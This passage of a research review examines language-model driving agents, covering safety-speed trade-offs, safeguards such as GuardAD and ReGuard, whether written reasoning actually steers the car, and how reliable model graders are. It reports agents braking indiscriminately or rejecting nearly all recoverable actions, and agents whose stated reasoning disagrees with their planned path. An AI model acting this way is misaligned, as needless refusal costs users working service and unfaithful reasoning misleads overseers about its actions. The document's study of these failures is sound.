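On the highway, Gemma's share of collision-free runs was 15 percentage points higher than the reinforcement-learning policy's. It achieved this by driving slowly for a highway. At its speed of 20.5 metres per second (74 km/h), a kilometre takes 49 seconds, compared with 38 at the other policy's speed. Gemma never changed lanes on either road.

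Part of a slow car's apparent safety comes from the simulator. Anvar and colleagues point out that faster cars soon leave a slow one behind, so it has little traffic left to hit. On a real highway, fast traffic would keep coming up from behind, and a slow car might be in more danger.

Driving slowly was not enough to be safe, even in this simulator. Qwen drove more slowly than the reinforcement-learning policy on both roads and crashed more often. In one example, the time to collision was one second in the car's own lane and the left lane, but four seconds in the right lane. Both language models slowed the car, despite an instruction in the prompt to prefer a lane change in such cases.

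The reinforcement-learning policy also became safer and slower as it trained. On the highway, more than doubling its training raised the share of runs without a collision from 64% to 79% and lowered the speed score from 0.74 to 0.64. Anvar and colleagues then trained hybrid policies, adding a language model's rating of each action to the rewards. In the 36 results they report for these policies, covering three roads, no hybrid had both fewer collisions and a higher speed than the ordinary policy with the same amount of training. These findings strongly support a trade-off in this simulator, though none of the drivers had a separate safeguard, and both language models were small ones from 2025.

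Retraining a driving agent can also make it overcautious. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained existing driving agents to handle pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. They inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian into 3D reconstructions of recorded streets. For each scene, they also made a control scene with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, where hard braking is unnecessary.

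The table shows some of their open-loop results. ReCogDrive combines a language model with a separate planner, while LAW contains no language model. The collision-free rate measures how often the plans avoid the pedestrian during the critical part of the scene. The other two columns come from the control scenes. All three measures run from 0 to 1.

| Driver | Collision-free rate | Unnecessary braking rate | Progress |
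|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, before this training | 0.390 | 0.001 | 0.884 |
| ReCogDrive, three rounds with control scenes | 0.751 | 0.003 | 0.669 |
| ReCogDrive, trained without control scenes | 0.944 | 0.050 | 0.224 |
| LAW, before this training | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| LAW, five rounds with control scenes | 0.791 | 0.006 | 0.872 |

When trained without control scenes, ReCogDrive avoided the pedestrian far more often, but made only a third as much progress when there was no pedestrian. Luo and colleagues conclude that it had learned to brake indiscriminately. Another of their measures supports this. After the pedestrian appeared, the model braked harder in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% when it was trained with control scenes.

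Unnecessary braking rose from 0.003 to 0.050, which seems small compared with the loss of progress. The measure counts only excessive braking, so it presumably misses a car that slows gently or never picks up speed. A tester who used only this measure would have missed most of the drop in performance.

LAW is the extreme case. Before post-training, it had the highest collision-free rate in the table, but it braked unnecessarily in every control scene and hardly moved. In closed-loop tests, it hit no pedestrians but never got past the point where its path crossed theirs, and its progress was 0.040. Luo and colleagues had adapted LAW from six cameras to three, which may have contributed to the stalling. After post-training, its open-loop plans hit pedestrians more often but made nearly eight times as much progress in the control scenes.

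AutoVLA, the other language-model driver in the study, is a counterexample. Over five rounds of training with control scenes, its collision-free rate rose from 0.261 to 0.579 and its progress from 0.751 to 0.914. Five rounds of the same training lowered ReCogDrive's progress from 0.884 to 0.733.

### The cost of delay

A safeguard also takes time to run, which delays the car's response. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 1.36 seconds per decision for DriveLM alone and 1.77 seconds with GuardAD. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 5.7 metres in the extra 0.41 seconds. For Dolphins, the time rises from 2.75 to 3.54 seconds, which adds 11 metres at the same speed.

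A test on recorded scenes usually ignores this delay. The grader judges whether the revised answer would prevent the accident as if the car had not moved while the safeguard ran. In the cyclist scene, the gap closes at 13 metres per second, so it shrinks by 5.3 metres during GuardAD's average delay with DriveLM, which could cause a collision in a case the grader counted as a success.

A car can make up for the delay by driving more slowly, but this reduces its performance. A car that brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared and responds after 1.36 seconds stops from 50 km/h in 33.7 metres. If it responds after 1.77 seconds, it has to drive at about 45 km/h to stop in the same distance.

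The averages probably understate the delay in dangerous cases. Most of the extra time falls on these cases because GuardAD revises an action only after detecting a violation. If it revised half of DriveLM's answers and added no time to the rest, each revision would take 0.82 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11.4 metres.

The published times are also surprisingly short for what GuardAD does. GuardAD can prevent an accident only by changing Dolphins' answer. It lowered Dolphins' accident rate by 56.83 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, so it must have revised at least about 57% of the answers. Each revision runs Dolphins again. If the second run took as long as the first, 2.75 seconds, the average delay would be at least 0.57 × 2.75 = 1.6 seconds, about twice the 0.79 seconds that Zhang and colleagues measured. Either the second run is much faster, perhaps because the software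 reuses earlier work, or the timings leave out part of the process. The timings also come from a server with eight data-centre processors, and a car would have much less computing power.

A forced stop avoids most of this delay because it needs no second answer. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also avoids most of it, because it only does some arithmetic on outputs that the driving network has already produced. Action revision gives a better answer than a forced stop but gives it later, and the accident-video tests measure only the quality of the answer. The comparison between the two is therefore less one-sided than the answer scores suggest.

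### Planning a recovery early enough

Defenders of safeguards can reply that much of this loss in performance comes from intervening too late. A safeguard that detects danger only at the last moment has to brake hard or abort, but with earlier detection it may be able to steer around the danger and continue.

ReGuard tries to do this by asking whether the car could still recover after an action. Its starting point is the value

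V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the track, and is negative once the car has hit an obstacle or left the track. For each way of steering, the inner part of the formula finds the closest the car ever comes to failure. The outer part picks the way of steering that keeps this distance largest. If V is negative, the car will crash whatever it does, so the safeguard has to act while V is still positive.

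A worked example shows why looking one step ahead is not enough. In the prompt for the simulation of Pandya and colleagues, the car moves at 10 metres per second, chooses a direction every half-second and has a turning radius of 12 metres. Suppose an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres lies straight ahead. The car can just miss it by turning as sharply as possible when the obstacle's centre is

√((12 + 10)² − 12²) = 18.4 metres

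away, which leaves 8.4 metres to its edge. One step covers only 5 metres. A monitor like LlamaGuard, which learned to predict whether the next step will hit something, sounds the alarm when the edge is within 5 metres, and by then the car can no longer turn away.

For the driving tests, Pandya and colleagues also added the goal of reaching the end of the track to ReGuard's training. A plan has a positive value only if it gets there without a failure, which keeps the recovery from just circling in a safe spot.

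In a separate test, each safeguard steered the car on its own. The last column shows how often the safeguard rejected an action as unsafe when the best possible recovery could still have kept the car safe. This is roughly how often it intervened unnecessarily.

| Safeguard | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact simulator data | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
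| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 100% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the controller's success rate and rejected almost no recoverable actions. GPT-5 and GPT-4o rejected nearly all recoverable actions and still crashed far more often, so their false alarms did not make them safer. ReGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it trained for 66 hours in the simulation, while the GPT models had only a prompt.

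When supervising other models, ReGuard also brought more runs to the goal than LlamaGuard. It raised few false alarms, but it recognized only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail and misclassified the rest as recoverable. A stricter threshold would presumably catch more of these actions but also reject more harmless ones. Planning ahead therefore makes the trade-off much milder but doesn't remove it.

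The test is also simpler than real driving in ways that help ReGuard. The car has two fixed obstacles to avoid, and the text gives their exact distances and angles. The car can't brake, so the test doesn't show whether steering to safety is better than slowing down.

Slowing down early can also preserve progress, as Luo and colleagues found when they tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track. A pedestrian dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. The original model got past safely in one of five trials, and the version with open-loop post-training did so in four of five. When the dummy appeared, the post-trained version was typically moving at 2.87 metres per second and was 3.6 seconds from the dummy's path, compared with 3.98 metres per second and 1.9 seconds for the original.

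In trials without the dummy, the trained version's lowest speed was typically 3.91 metres per second, slightly above the original's 3.62, so its caution did not seem to slow it down. This seems inconsistent with the other trials, because the two situations should look the same until the dummy appears, and the car should slow to about 2.87 metres per second in both. With only five trials of each kind, the speeds may have varied a lot. A version with further, closed-loop training passed the dummy safely in only two of five trials.

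## The view that answering well and driving well are separate abilities

The other two views assume that an agent's account of a scene affects what the car does next. Song and colleagues, who built Senna-2, describe a case where it had too little effect. In a closed-loop run of the earlier system Senna, the language model correctly chose "decelerate", but the separate planner responded too late and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

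If answering and driving are separate abilities, answer scores and accident rates should sometimes diverge. An agent can learn to describe scenes well and to plan paths well without using the descriptions in its planning. Better descriptions or better planning could then improve one measure without changing the other.

The argument applies mainly to agents that write their reasoning before producing a trajectory. It is weaker when the text is itself the action, because changing a word then changes the driving. Guan and colleagues note that surveys of vision-language driving have paid less attention to whether language improves closed-loop planning than to question answering and explanation.

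### Training with and without written reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents need their written reasoning. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 training samples from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with detailed annotations. Each sample contains camera images and text about the car's current state, recent positions and route. The agent learns to return a paragraph of reasoning followed by the path the human driver took.

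GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after receiving the annotations and the human's future path, with instructions to sound as if it were predicting. Because the reasoning explains a path that was already fixed, an agent trained on it may more easily learn the text and the path separately.

The researchers trained several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leaving out different parts of the data each time, and tested each version on 2,800 scenarios. The table gives the collision rate and nuPlan's scores over three seconds, where higher scores are better.

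| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| No past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No past positions or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| No text about the car or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Without reasoning, the closed-loop score rose by 0.22 points and the collision rate by 0.40 percentage points. If the rate is a share of the 2,800 scenarios, the increase is about 11 collisions, which could be chance. Removing the images as well made almost no difference. Removing the text about the car and route, while keeping the images and reasoning, lowered the closed-loop score by 13 points and tripled the collision rate. A second model, LLaVA-1.6, collided less often without reasoning or images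 than in its full version (2.09% against 3.05%).

Song and colleagues conclude that the planned path comes mainly from the text about the car's state and history, and that the reasoning is a by-product of training. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. They also tried to strengthen the link between reasoning and planning with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for accurate plans and for using the expected format, with reasoning first and then a path. The closed-loop score fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74.

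To see how closely this last version followed the text about its own motion, they gave it a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of its forward speed. They then calculated

relative shift = distance the planned endpoint moved / (δ · v · T),

where δ is the size of the false speed as a fraction of the real speed v, and T is the length of the plan. An agent that trusted the images would have a ratio near 0, and one that followed the false number exactly would have a ratio of 1. For a car at 8 metres per second and a three-second plan, the denominator is 0.1 × 8 × 3 = 2.4 metres. The measured average was 2.17, which would move the endpoint by 5.2 metres. GPT-4o, which had no training on DriveMind, had a ratio of 1.35. When the researchers mirrored the car's past positions, the planned turn changed sides as well, although in every case they inspected the written reasoning still gave the right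 direction.

The agent without images can't see a cyclist, yet it scores as well as an agent that can, which shows how little driving ability this test requires. This is ego-state leakage again. If the human driver had already begun to brake, the agent can infer this from its recent positions and continue braking. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores reflect a weakness of the evaluation. Their results are good evidence that reasoning was unnecessary in these scenarios, but much weaker evidence that it would be unnecessary if a cyclist appeared after the last recorded position.

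Their analysis of attention, which measures how heavily a model draws on each part of its input, is also less conclusive than they suggest. In the final layer, 27% of the attention during planning went to the text about the car and route, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. The reasoning's share is not negligible, and measuring attention doesn't establish whether the reasoning changed the path.

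### Editing the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that these ablations compare different models. A model trained without reasoning may find its path in another way and still succeed, even if the model trained with reasoning relies on what it writes. Testing for that reliance requires changing the written reasoning and checking whether the same model's path changes.

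The DriveMind paper does contain one test of this kind. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the agent's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the agent continue to its plan. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. The paper now cites work from 2026, so Song and colleagues may have added the test after the version that Manalu and colleagues criticize. The test covers a single agent, which the researchers trained themselves, and the paper reports only average scores for it.

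Manalu and colleagues instead tested four published agents and edited their reasoning in five ways:

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision from another scene.
- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate: reverse the decision with a fixed template.

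Even harmless rewording can shift a path a little, so they also paraphrased each text and subtracted that shift:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. A negative effect means that the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives these distances in metres for 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, another collection of real drives.

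| Agent and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
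| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's planned path depends much more on whether reasoning text is present than on what the text means. Deleting the text moves the path 19% to 26% as far as blanking the cameras does, while substituting a decision from another scene moves it 0.5% to 4% as far. ORION behaves similarly, and changing its written decision has no more effect than paraphrasing it. This may be because ORION's planner receives an internal representation from the language model rather than the written words.

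Rewriting Alpamayo-R1's decision text changes its path, but swapping or negating the decision hardly does. All three edits change Alpamayo-1.5's path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras does. The two models have the same architecture, but Alpamayo-1.5 had additional reinforcement learning. That training may have strengthened the link between text and path, though one pair of models can't establish this.

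The results for Alpamayo-1.5 are the best argument against relying on ablations. Changing what its reasoning recommends moves the path by about half a metre, but deleting the reasoning moves it by only half a centimetre, so an ablation would suggest that the reasoning is useless. The agent apparently reaches much the same path from the images alone, but follows a false statement when the reasoning contains one.

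Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a driver who suddenly can't see will change course a great deal. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres on average, again after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. On a narrow street, a two-metre shift can make the difference between hitting and missing a cyclist, but the distance alone doesn't show whether the new path is safer.

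### Removing an object, and checking the stated direction

In their other intervention, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene and let the agent write new reasoning. They took the object that an agent had cited as the reason for its action, erased it from the camera images and ran the agent again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA, but not with ORION.

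All three agents stopped mentioning the erased object, so their reasoning does respond to the images, but their paths did not always follow the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's written plan was to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the object erased, its written plan was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the test shows that such disagreements exist but not that they are common.

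They do give rates for a simpler check, run on unedited scenes, that compares the direction an agent states with the side where its path ends.

| Agent and scenes | Paths that match the stated direction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

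Whether a model's text agrees with its path is poor evidence of whether the text causes the path. AutoVLA's text and path usually agree even though edits to the text barely change the path, perhaps because both follow from the same images and route instruction. The Alpamayo agents' text and path agree about as often as they would by chance, even though Alpamayo-1.5's path responds most consistently to changes in the text's meaning. This low agreement may be partly due to how it is measured, since a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started.

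### Passing stated facts to a planner

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, used a planner that contains no language model, Drive-JEPA, and left it unchanged throughout. A separate vision-language model wrote a sheet of facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the positions and speeds of other road users and the distance the car could travel before it had to stop. Keeping the two models separate makes the language model's influence easier to trace.

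In real scenes that required a stop, training raised the share of stated free distances within 2 metres of the truth from 1% to 72%. But the trained model still described the way as clear in one in five of those scenes, and it missed about a third of red lights.

The researchers gave the facts to the planner in two ways. The first fed them as extra input to learned components, either a re-ranker that chose among the planner's 32 candidate paths or a retrained version of the planner's output stage. The second used them in a safeguard with five fixed rules. For the cyclist, the safeguard would project their position forward at the stated speed, discard every candidate path that came within half a metre of them, and take the remaining path that the planner scored highest. If no path remained, the safeguard kept the planner's original choice.

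They measured the result with EPDMS, an extended version of NAVSIM's PDMS that also checks traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. The table covers navhard, a set of difficult scenes. Differences are in score points, with 95% intervals.

| Use of the facts | Score | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, model's facts | 43.6 | No facts | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) |
| Rules, model's facts | 43.6 | Facts from another scene | +3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) |
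| Rules, model's facts | 43.6 | Same frames changed without facts | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Rules, exact facts | 45.6 | Same frames changed without facts | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| Input to re-ranker | 35.5 | Re-ranker without facts | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.6) |
| Input to retrained output stage | 39.4 | Same stage without facts | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) |

The re-ranker used the facts, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of frames, but they didn't help it choose better paths. Both learned components scored below the original planner's 41.2 even without the facts, so a better design might benefit from them.

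The rules improved the score, but whether the facts were the reason is less certain. As a control, Jain and colleagues switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The rules scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the interval just includes zero. Exact facts from the map and annotations gave a clear advantage, so accurate information can help. However, further training that made several of the model's facts more accurate reduced the gain over using no facts from 2.4 points to 1.2.

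The same group then built a stronger system by adding a path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, neither of which used the facts. These additions raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8. A rule that limited how far the car could travel, based on the stated free distance, raised that score by only 0.3 points and lowered the score on navtest, a set of mostly ordinary scenes, by 2.0 points.

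The limit raised the score by 3.7 points on the 344 navtest scenes in which the original planner collided, left the road, drove against traffic or ran a red light. It lowered the score by 2.1 points on all the others, because it shortened paths that were already safe. On the failing scenes, distances taken from another scene worked about as well as the correct ones, although the intervals are wide. The limit may have helped there by making the car stop earlier, whether or not the distance was correct.

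The practical advantage of the rules is that a person can trace every intervention to a stated fact, though that fact may be wrong. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 changed frames.

### What correlations across models can show

The opposing evidence comes from *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark that tests 15 vision-language models on both answering questions and driving. The questions have three levels: perceiving a single scene, combining information across cameras and time, and predicting what will happen. In the closed-loop test, each model drives through 100 simulated scenarios, and its score is the product of route progress, safety and efficiency.

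The benchmark compares the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two positions. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlations with closed-loop driving are 0.664 for perception, 0.596 for combining information and 0.418 for prediction. For 15 models, 0.664 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3.5 places between the rankings, compared with about 6 if they were unrelated.

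Across these models, better answers about a scene tend to accompany better driving, which counts against the strongest claim that the two abilities are separate. But with only 15 models, the strength of the relation is uncertain. Approximate 95% intervals for the correlations are 0.23 to 0.88 for perception, 0.12 to 0.85 for combining information and −0.12 to 0.77 for prediction, so the correlation for prediction could be zero. The driving ranks are also uncertain, because each model had a single run and five of them scored between 0.70 and 0.90, while the best scored 12.62.

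Even a perfect correlation between models' answers and their driving would not show how changing one model's answers affects its driving. Larger models may perceive scenes better, which could improve both their answers and their driving. A safeguard that adds "a cyclist is approaching" to an agent's text improves the answer without improving the agent's perception. The models in the driving test also output steering and speed without any explanation, so the correlation can't show whether written reasoning guides the car.

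A training experiment in *DriveHierarchy* is more informative because it changes a single model. After training only on driving questions, Qwen3-VL-8B drove considerably better.

| Training questions | Change in average answer score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0.90 |
| Distances and locating objects | +2.14 points | 4.94 |
| Counting across cameras and spatial relations | +0.42 points | 5.17 |
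| Predicting road users' behaviour | +7.12 points | 4.60 |
| All groups | +20.88 points | 8.02 |

Answering and driving evidently share something that training can improve, but the gain in answer scores poorly predicts the gain in driving. Training on questions about cameras and spatial relations barely changed the average answer score, because the model improved on those questions but got worse on others. Yet this training improved driving more than training on questions about behaviour did.

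It is also unclear what the model learned. The simulator keeps the previous command when it can't read a reply, so training on short, strictly formatted answers might have helped the model give usable commands. Training a version on unrelated questions in the same format would test this. The driving score also combines three measures, so an increase from 0.90 to 8.02 doesn't show that collisions fell.

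### Training the decision and the path to agree

If text and path can come apart, one response is to train them to agree. In Senna-2's training, a fixed rule classifies the planner's path as, for example, "decelerate" or "turn left", and a variable C is 1 if this matches the language model's decision and 0 if it doesn't. After ordinary training in the first stage, the second stage uses the loss

L = (1 − C) · (L_path + γ · L_decision),

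where the two terms in brackets measure errors against the human driver's path and decision, and γ sets their balance. When decision and path agree, the loss is zero and nothing changes. When they disagree, training pulls both towards what the human did.

The third stage uses simulated driving. It first adjusts the planner for safety and efficiency, then trains the language model to choose the decision that matches the adjusted path. The decision and the path therefore agree in this stage partly because training fits the decision to the path, which is the reverse of reasoning that guides action.

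Song and colleagues measure agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Training completed | Agreement | At-fault collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.701 | 14.4% |
| Second stage | 0.764 | 11.8% |
| Third stage | 0.760 | 7.7% |

In the second stage, agreement rose and at-fault collisions fell by 2.6 percentage points (18% in relative terms, or about seven of the 256 test clips). This fits the idea that agreement makes driving safer, though the extra training on human driving might have helped by itself. At-fault collisions fell more in the third stage, by 4.1 percentage points (35%), even though agreement did not increase. Senna had much lower agreement than Senna-2 had after its second stage (0.637 against 0.764) but a slightly lower at-fault collision rate (11.1% against 11.8%).

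Another of their tests suggests that the stated decision matters less than the language model behind it. After first-stage training, adding the language model halved the at-fault collision rate, from 28.8% to 14.4%. The planner receives both the decision and the language model's internal representation of the scene. The rate was 15.1% without the decision and 14.8% without the internal representation. Either input alone provides almost all of the benefit, so a language model can make driving safer even when the planner never receives its stated decision.

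### Changing only the answer

To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to rerun the same scene in a closed-loop test, change only what the agent writes and count collisions. Each experiment above does part of this. Song and colleagues swapped the decision of their DriveMind agent in a closed-loop test, but reported a three-second driving score instead of collisions. Manalu and colleagues measured how far paths moved, but did not have the agents drive them. The Senna-2 researchers ran the same reconstructed scene several times and forced the language model's decision to "accelerate", "keep speed" or "decelerate". The car followed the decision each time, but the road was empty, so the runs could not show whether the decision affects collisions.

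A fuller version could use the narrow street with the parked van. Every run would start at the same moment, with the same rules for how the cyclist moves. The agent would drive with one of four texts: its own reasoning, a paraphrase of it, a correct statement that a cyclist is in the way, or a false statement that the road is clear. The tester would have to replace the text at every step, or the agent would soon write its own again. The scenes would diverge once the car moved differently, but only because of the text.

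If answering and driving are separate, the collision rate should be about the same in all four conditions. If the text guides the car, the false statement should cause more collisions than the paraphrase, and the correct statement should cause fewer. The test would need many dangerous scenes and more than one agent, since AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 respond so differently to edits. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 20% and 30% would require about 290 independent runs in each condition, but comparing runs from the same scene would reduce that number.

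False and correct statements might also have unequal effects. An agent like Alpamayo-1.5, whose path hardly changes when its reasoning is removed, might crash more often with false text but no less often with correct text. In that case, a safeguard that improved its answers would not make it safer.

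## Whether a model's verdict can stand in for a collision

GuardAD's headline safety result, an average drop of about 32 percentage points in accident rate, comes from GPT-4o's verdicts on what agents wrote about recorded videos rather than from driving tests. Such verdicts can stand in for collisions only if they usually match what would happen if a car carried out the agent's action. Using them to measure a safeguard's effect also requires that the grader be wrong about as often with the safeguard as without it.

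### Two graders, one set of answers

DriveLM without a safeguard has an accident rate of 64.13% when graded by GPT-4o and 81.28% when graded by Qwen-3. If both models graded the same replies, they disagreed on between 17.15% and 54.59% of them. The disagreement can exceed the difference between the rates because each model may count accidents that the other doesn't. Similar rates therefore don't guarantee agreement. The two rates for EM-VLM4AD differ by only 2.41 percentage points, but the models could still have disagreed on anywhere from 2% to 90% of cases.

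Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and Pₑ the share expected by chance. With DriveLM's two accident rates, Pₑ is 0.59 and Pₒ can't exceed 0.83, so kappa is at most 0.58. For comparison, pairs of human annotators averaged 0.80 in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of grading models outside driving.

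The table, in percentage points, shows that Qwen-3 is not simply stricter by a fixed amount. If it were, the difference would cancel out when comparing an agent with and without a safeguard.

| Agent | Qwen-3's accident rate minus GPT-4o's, no safeguard | Same difference with GuardAD | Reduction according to GPT-4o | Reduction according to Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | +17.15 | −2.81 | 28.52 | 48.48 |
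| Dolphins | +3.02 | +8.94 | 56.83 | 50.91 |
| EM-VLM4AD | +2.41 | +6.04 | 10.87 | 7.24 |

Qwen-3 rates DriveLM alone much worse than GPT-4o does, but rates DriveLM with GuardAD slightly better. The estimated benefit of GuardAD for this agent therefore depends heavily on the grader, although it is large with either.

The graders also rank the two agents' answers in opposite orders. Dolphins scores higher than DriveLM on GPT Score (47.69 to 42.42) but lower on Qwen Score (10.05 to 17.99). Its GPT Score is higher even though GPT-4o predicts that it will crash more often than DriveLM.

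### One model in several roles

In these experiments, GPT-4o writes GuardAD's added text, judges accidents and grades answers.

When one model grades both safety and answers, a single change can look like two improvements. The GPT grader in *WaymoQA* (2025), another collection of driving questions, awards up to 50 points for factual correctness, 30 for completeness and 20 for clarity, and gives the most weight to the final manoeuvre in planning questions. If an agent changes "hold speed" to "slow down" for the cyclist, a grader with this rubric could add most of the 50 points for correctness, and it would probably also mark the collision as avoided.

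GuardAD's results suggest that judged accident rates and answer scores overlap only partially, since the answer scores evidently reward something besides caution. With the forced stop, judged accidents and answer scores both fall, according to both graders. With action revision, EM-VLM4AD has the highest accident rate and the highest answer score of the three agents, again according to both graders.

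GPT-4o also writes the added text, which raises a different problem. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that grading models favour models trained on data from a related source, such as the grader itself or another model in its family. GuardAD involves no such training, but the agent may repeat GPT-4o's phrasing, which GPT-4o then grades. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Qwen-3, LLaVA and Gemini as writers and chose GPT-4o because it gave the best results. If GPT-4o also graded that comparison, a preference for its own phrasing could have influenced the choice.

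The best evidence against GPT-4o favouring its own text is that Qwen-3, which didn't write the text, finds larger average gains. This is convincing for answer scores, where Qwen-3 finds a larger gain for every agent. For accidents, the larger average reduction comes entirely from DriveLM. Qwen-3's reduction is 5.92 percentage points smaller than GPT-4o's for Dolphins and 3.63 points smaller for EM-VLM4AD, where the difference is a third of GPT-4o's reduction. GPT-4o's preference for its own text therefore can't explain most of the effect on DriveLM or Dolphins, but it could explain a noticeable part of the small effect on EM-VLM4AD. Both graders might also be too lenient towards cautious wording, and comparing them can't reveal this.

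A better test would have each model write the added text and grade the results of both versions. If R(w, g) is the reduction in judged accidents when model w writes and model g grades, then

self-preference = [R(GPT, GPT) − R(Qwen, GPT)] − [R(GPT, Qwen) − R(Qwen, Qwen)].

Suppose GPT-4o's text reduces accidents by 6 percentage points more than Qwen-3's when GPT-4o grades, but by only 1 point more when Qwen-3 grades. The 5-point difference would suggest that the graders score their own text more favourably.

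### What ten repeats measure

DriveLM's GPT-judged accident rate had a standard deviation of only 0.13 percentage points over ten repeats, but that doesn't measure how much the rate would change with different accidents.

For that, the relevant figure is the standard error over scenes,

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6413 × 0.3587 / 1,000) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. Counting the repeats as 10,000 separate cases would shrink the standard error to 0.5 points, but this would be wrong because the repeats add no new scenes.

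The same calculation for a safeguard's effect must account for each video appearing in both conditions. For GuardAD's 28.52-point reduction with DriveLM, the standard error is between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many verdicts changed in each direction. The choice of videos is therefore very unlikely to explain the reduction. But Qwen-3's estimate is 20 points higher, and adding more videos would make each grader's estimate more precise without bringing the two closer together.

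### How closely grading models match people

Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, tested 25 models on DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other rare events. The models described each clip, and a grading model judged whether the description matched the event in a reference that people had checked against the frames. The researchers chose the grader by comparing candidates' verdicts with the consensus of three people on replies from five models.

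DeepSeekV3 had an average kappa of 0.96 with the human consensus, Llama 3.1 had 0.85, and a panel of three cheaper models had only 0.54. The panel accepted a reply if any member did, so one lenient member could pass a wrong answer.

DeepSeekV3's agreement with human graders is excellent, but both compared a description with a reference, without the video. This shows that DeepSeekV3 can identify whether two texts describe the same event. An accident verdict requires working out what would have happened if the car had acted differently, and a description of the recorded accident doesn't contain that information. A similar limit applies to *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), whose GPT-4o grader is given only the question, reference answer and reply for most question types.

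Giving the grader the video might not solve this. On DashBench, GPT-5 reported that something unusual or dangerous was happening in 97.83% of clips, but its explanation matched the reference in only 46.52%. Every clip contains such an event, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on the first measure. Some models also described real collisions as near-misses, including one in which a car drove into the side of a tram. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), most models answered multiple-choice questions just as accurately with corrupted images or no images. A grader with these weaknesses might not recognize the recorded collision, let alone judge whether braking would have prevented it.

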